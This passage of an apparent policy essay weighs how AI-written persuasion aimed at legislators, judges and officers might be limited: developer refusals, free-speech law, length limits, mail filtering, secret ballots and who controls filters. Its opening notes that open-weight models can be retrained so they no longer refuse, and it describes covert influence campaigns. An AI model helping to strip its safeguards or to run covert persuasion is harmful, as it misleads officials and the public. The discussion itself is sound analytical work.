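Open-weight models are a more basic obstacle to these limits. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see the requests or close an account. A licence such as Meta's still forbids deception, but someone running a covert campaign can ignore it. Someone with technical skill can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses to help.

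AI models need not be the most advanced to be persuasive. In a large study of British adults, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that extra training could make a small downloadable model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

Refusals and account bans are still useful against senders who lack the skill or patience to avoid them. They also push some operators towards weaker tools. But a foreign intelligence service has the staff to run its own models, so officials should not rely on AI companies to stop it.

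### The free-speech objection

The main objection to these limits is that people have a right to try to persuade their government, with whatever help they choose. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, but their rules matter more as people come to depend on AI for writing. A blanket ban on AI help with lobbying would also be unfair, because a security company could hire a lobbyist instead, while a tenant with poor English might have no other help with her letter.

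This is a strong argument against OpenAI's undefined ban on lobbying, but a weak one against rules on deception, which need not favour any opinion. In June 2026 OpenAI described banning accounts, probably from China, that had posted comments claiming that AI data centres raised families' electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that view. The problem was that the accounts appeared to be part of a covert operation. Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* likewise states that the company's rules on networks of fake accounts apply regardless of content or ideology.

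Neutral rules can still produce biased refusals. The Turing Institute researchers found that models that refused requests did so more often when asked to write from a right-wing perspective. Anthropic publishes a method and data for testing whether its models treat political views evenly. Companies could test refusals the same way and publish the results.

Legislators have less freedom than companies to punish deception. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a general ban on deceptive political messages would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Disclosure rules are more likely to survive one, since the Court upheld a narrowed version of an earlier lobbying disclosure law in *United States v. Harriss* (1954). Congress could more safely require senders to name their sponsors than forbid AI systems to be persuasive.

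### Slower and shorter messages

Another option is to limit how fast and how much AI systems write. In the British experiments, holding an AI system to human speed and message length removed its advantage over the coached debaters. Such a limit applies equally to every opinion, without anyone having to judge the sender's motives.

A limit on the length of answers would be a poor rule for AI systems in general. People often want long answers, and a developer cannot easily tell which ones someone will use to persuade an official. The limit would not stop short lies or bribes, and a sender could avoid it by using an open-weight model or splitting a long argument among many invented people.

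Limits work better when the official's own institution sets them, because they then apply no matter which model the sender used. A senator's office could accept only two-page submissions and require a source for every factual claim. A military service could require the same of any legal memo sent to a commander before a domestic operation. If a commander needs ten minutes to check each citation, a 12-page memo with 40 citations would take nearly seven hours to check. A two-page memo with the same number of citations per page would have about seven, which would take a little over an hour.

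## Protection from influence against responsiveness to the public

Many safeguards restrict some people's access to officials more than others', although some, such as a two-page limit on submissions to a senator, apply to everyone. Safeguards can also block information that officials need. If a senator heard from nobody, she would be protected from manipulative messages, but voters couldn't warn her that an emergency-powers bill might close a local newspaper.

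Insulation means keeping officials out of reach of people who want to sway them. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Tailored influence changes officials' decisions.
2. The changes follow neither good reasons nor constituents' wishes.
3. Safeguards remove more bad influence than good.
4. The people who run the safeguards can be trusted.

The argument depends on all four. Each is more plausible for some offices than for others because judges, officers and legislators owe the public different things.

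### What each office owes the public

A judge should decide a case on reasons the parties had a chance to answer. In *Federalist No. 78* (1788), Hamilton argued that independent judges protect the constitution and individual rights when "the arts of designing men" have stirred up the public. A judge who followed public opinion could not do this. Blocking most attempts to approach a judge therefore does little harm, since the parties can still make their case in court.

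An officer must obey the civilian government's lawful orders. People who want the army to act differently should press the government, because officers who took direction from anyone who wrote to them would endanger it. In March 1783, anonymous letters urged American officers camped at Newburgh, New York, to defy Congress over unpaid wages, and George Washington had to talk them out of it in person. But officers still need facts that bear on whether an order is lawful. If a demonstrator writes to an officer that there are children in the square, he should be able to read her message.

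Legislators owe their constituents a hearing, but people have long disagreed about how far they must also follow their constituents' wishes. A legislator who votes as constituents instruct is called a delegate, and one who votes as she judges best is called a trustee. Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He told the voters who had just elected him to the British Parliament that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". He argued that if members arrived with binding instructions, the decision would come before the discussion.

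But Burke also called for "the most unreserved communication" with voters and said that a representative should always seriously consider their opinions. Under his theory, a senator may vote against the wishes expressed in her mail, but she must still read it.

The first US Congress took a similar position. The *Debate in House of Representatives* of August 15, 1789 records that Thomas Tucker moved to add a right "to instruct their Representatives" to what became the First Amendment. The House rejected his motion by 41 votes to 10 but kept the right to petition the government. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not oblige policymakers to listen to petitioners. An American senator's duty to hear her constituents is therefore mainly political, and the courts would probably not stop her from filtering her mail.

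### The risks of distance from voters

In *Federalist* no. 63, Madison made a strong case for putting some distance between legislators and the public. He wrote that people are sometimes "misled by the artful misrepresentations of interested men" into demanding measures they later regret. A senate with six-year terms could hold out until the public had reconsidered. He also thought longer terms would make senators more accountable for policies that take years to work.

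Madison worried mainly about people who mislead the public. Someone who can profile every senator may find it easier to mislead the senate itself. Madison accepted that representatives might betray the people, but his remedy was to make separate bodies agree before a law could pass, which does not require cutting any of them off from voters.

Distance from voters can also leave a legislator dependent on someone else. Burke had upset his constituents so much by 1780 that he withdrew from the election and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, according to the editorial commentary in *Mr. Edmund Burke’s Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. In the United States, state legislatures originally chose senators, and some candidates bribed them. This was one reason Americans switched to electing senators directly in 1913.

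### Whether messages change votes

Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* gives good reasons to doubt the first premise. Political views are hard to shift, messages compete for scarce attention, and people discount sources they distrust.

But his argument is about elections, and in the emergency-powers case the sender has to influence only one person. Bribes and forgeries can also change a decision without changing anyone's political views.

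The best evidence that a message can change legislators' votes comes from a 2008 experiment in New Mexico. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

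The experiment does not show that the information changed any law. The House passed the tax rebate by 51 votes to 16, according to Vote Smart (2008), so the bill would have passed even if 17 supporters had switched sides.

It is also unclear whether the information spread. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) first concluded that legislators had shared the results with colleagues, making the total effect twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. In 2016, Coppock corrected a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology. The corrected analysis did not provide enough evidence to conclude that legislators had shared the results. Influencing one legislator may therefore not influence others.

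A later attempt to inform legislators mostly failed. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it in the first study and 2.3% in the second, and those who did were no more accurate about what their constituents thought.

The two projects differed in many ways, but one likely explanation is that the New Mexico legislators did not have to look for the results, which concerned proposals they were about to vote on. If so, officials are easier to reach with a short, relevant message just before a decision, and AI makes such messages quick to write.

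### Whether the changes are bad

The New Mexico experiment supports the first premise but counts against the second, because the messages made legislators more responsive to voters. Many legislators need help judging what voters want. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) reports surveys of 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014, in which politicians in both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. One possible reason is that Republican voters were more likely to contact them. If so, hearing from a wider range of people would make legislators better informed.

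But a sender with a stake in the outcome chooses what to send. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators the poll results regardless of what the results showed. The security company could commission the same kind of poll on the emergency-powers bill and send the senator the figures only if they suited it. Even if every number were correct, she would be misled about how much support the bill has across the country. She would need to know who paid for the poll and whether there were other polls.

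The second premise therefore holds fairly well for bribes, threats and deception, which give the senator no good reason to vote either way. It is much weaker for arguments. A tailored memo may be one-sided, and the most persuasive AI systems in the British experiments tended to be less accurate. But the memo may also point out a real flaw in the bill, so hearing the other side protects the senator better than never seeing the memo.

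### Who gets a meeting

The third premise depends partly on whom officials hear from now. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed the offices of 191 House members from one party who had not yet cosponsored its bill, asking each for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local members who had all donated to political campaigns. The emails to a random third of the offices called them "local campaign donors", while the rest called them "local constituents".

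| Who agreed to meet them | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but a large difference to whether anyone senior attended. The gap for members of Congress alone could be due to chance, because it compares five meetings with three, whereas the gaps that also count senior aides are very unlikely to be due to chance.

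The emails did not name the campaigns the donors had supported, although staff may have assumed that their own member's was among them. The experiment could not show whether offices hoped for future donations or thought donors would be better informed. It also provides little evidence about whether access changes policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups.

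### Who loses when offices filter messages

A filter on incoming mail could make this inequality worse, because the people with the best access to the senator do not depend on email to reach her. Suppose 1,000 of her 4,000 emails are fake, and her office uses software that catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly rejects 10% of the real emails. The software would remove 900 fake emails and 300 real ones.

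But suppose that 600 of the 3,000 real writers used AI or translation software, and that the filter rejects 30% of their emails and 5% of everyone else's. It then rejects 300 real emails, 180 of them from a group that sent only a fifth of the real mail. The security company's lobbyist can still telephone the senator's chief of staff, and he now has fewer people to compete with.

Schneier on Security's *Defending against AI Lobbyists* (2023), an essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, objects to this kind of dragnet. They argue that if a message expresses what a real person means, it should not matter whether AI helped to write it. They add that stricter identity checks do nothing to weaken people who are already powerful. They would rather limit campaign contributions, require more disclosure of who funds lobbying, and make it easier to take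 part in politics, for example through paid leave to testify and childcare at public meetings.

Careless filtering could also reduce public trust in the legislature. Simon thinks institutions' irresponsible use of AI may harm democracy more than AI persuasion does, and constituents who learned that software had discarded their letters would have reason to agree. A senator who believes most of her mail is fake also has an excuse to ignore all of it, but in the Southern California case, genuine opposition arrived alongside letters that residents had not authorised.

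AI may also widen access for people who have never had a lobbyist. Lobbyists are paid partly to track bills, since a legislature may consider thousands and most people never hear of the one that affects them. Schneier on Security's *AI and Political Lobbying* (2023), an earlier essay by the same two writers, links to a program that reads summaries of bills, assesses whether each one is relevant to a particular company and, if so, drafts a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. A tenants' association could use the same method at little cost.

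Schneier and Sanders welcome that possibility but expect AI to help the powerful most, because lobbying also requires money and insiders. The CREDO experiment somewhat supports their pessimism. AI could easily have written the group's email, but only a group with donors could honestly use the phrase that brought senior staff to the meeting.

The senator could give strangers a better chance by setting aside ten meetings a month for constituents and filling them by lottery. Her staff would have to verify only the people they drew. Someone who entered many fake applicants might waste some of the places, but a donation would not improve anyone's odds.

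### Open and secret votes

A legislature can also protect its members by hiding how they vote. Citizens vote in secret partly so that someone who buys a vote cannot check that he got it. If the senator voted in secret, neither the security company nor a man threatening to release her son's medical records could tell whether she had done what they wanted.

Her constituents could not tell either. Article I, Section 5 of the US Constitution, which the Quill Project quotes, leans towards openness. Each house must publish a journal, except for the parts it judges should stay secret, and one-fifth of the members present can require a record of how each member voted.

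James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli argued in 2019 that Congress had become too open. Before a 1970 reform, the House decided many amendments without recording how each member voted. Lobbyists follow such votes much more closely than most voters do, so publishing them made it easier to reward and punish members. The counterargument is that secrecy also hides a member who has sold her vote, because nobody can compare the vote with the donations she received or the shares she owns.

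Experience with secret voting abroad is mixed. Italy's Chamber of Deputies held its final votes on laws in secret until 1988, when it restricted the practice after members of the governing parties had repeatedly voted against their own government without having to answer for it. In South Korea, secrecy helped legislators resist a president. The National Assembly votes on impeachment by secret ballot, and on December 14, 2024, at least 12 members of President Yoon's party joined the opposition to impeach him. A week earlier, nearly all of the party's members had stayed away from the first impeachment vote, which blocked it and made anyone who took part visibly disloyal.

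Secret voting does not protect against deception, since a forged document can mislead a senator whether or not anyone sees her vote. A briber can also get around it by promising several members money if the bill passes, because the result is public. Voters have a strong claim to know who supported a state of emergency, so votes on measures like that should stay open. Secret votes are easier to justify when legislators are choosing or removing someone who could retaliate against them.

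### Who runs the safeguards

The fourth premise is doubtful because every filter lets someone decide what an official will not see. If the interior ministry ran parliament's email security, it could label criticism of its own bill as a foreign campaign and withhold it without telling the senator it was addressed to. Governments have already cited corruption and foreign influence to justify taking control of courts and investigators.

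Without safeguards, however, the senator would still not be free of control, because whoever could afford the most persistent campaign would have a large say in what she reads. Madison gave a similar answer to critics who feared that the US Senate would become an aristocracy. He wrote that people can endanger liberty by abusing their freedom, as rulers can by abusing their power, and he thought the first danger was greater in the United States. That is a reason to have some safeguards, but not to trust whoever runs them.

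A legislature can reduce how much trust the filter requires. Its own staff could run the filter under the joint control of government and opposition members, publish the rules and keep rejected messages where the senator can read them. In the example above, a quarter of the 1,200 rejected emails came from real people. If the senator read 50 of the rejected emails at random, she would expect to find about 12 of these, enough to show that the filter needed fixing.

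The premise is weakest for the colonel, because his own ministry may be the one sending the messages. It could block outside messages to officers before the operation and call this protection against disinformation. He would then hear only the ministry's case for clearing the square. Any such block should still let him read the news and call a lawyer the ministry did not choose.
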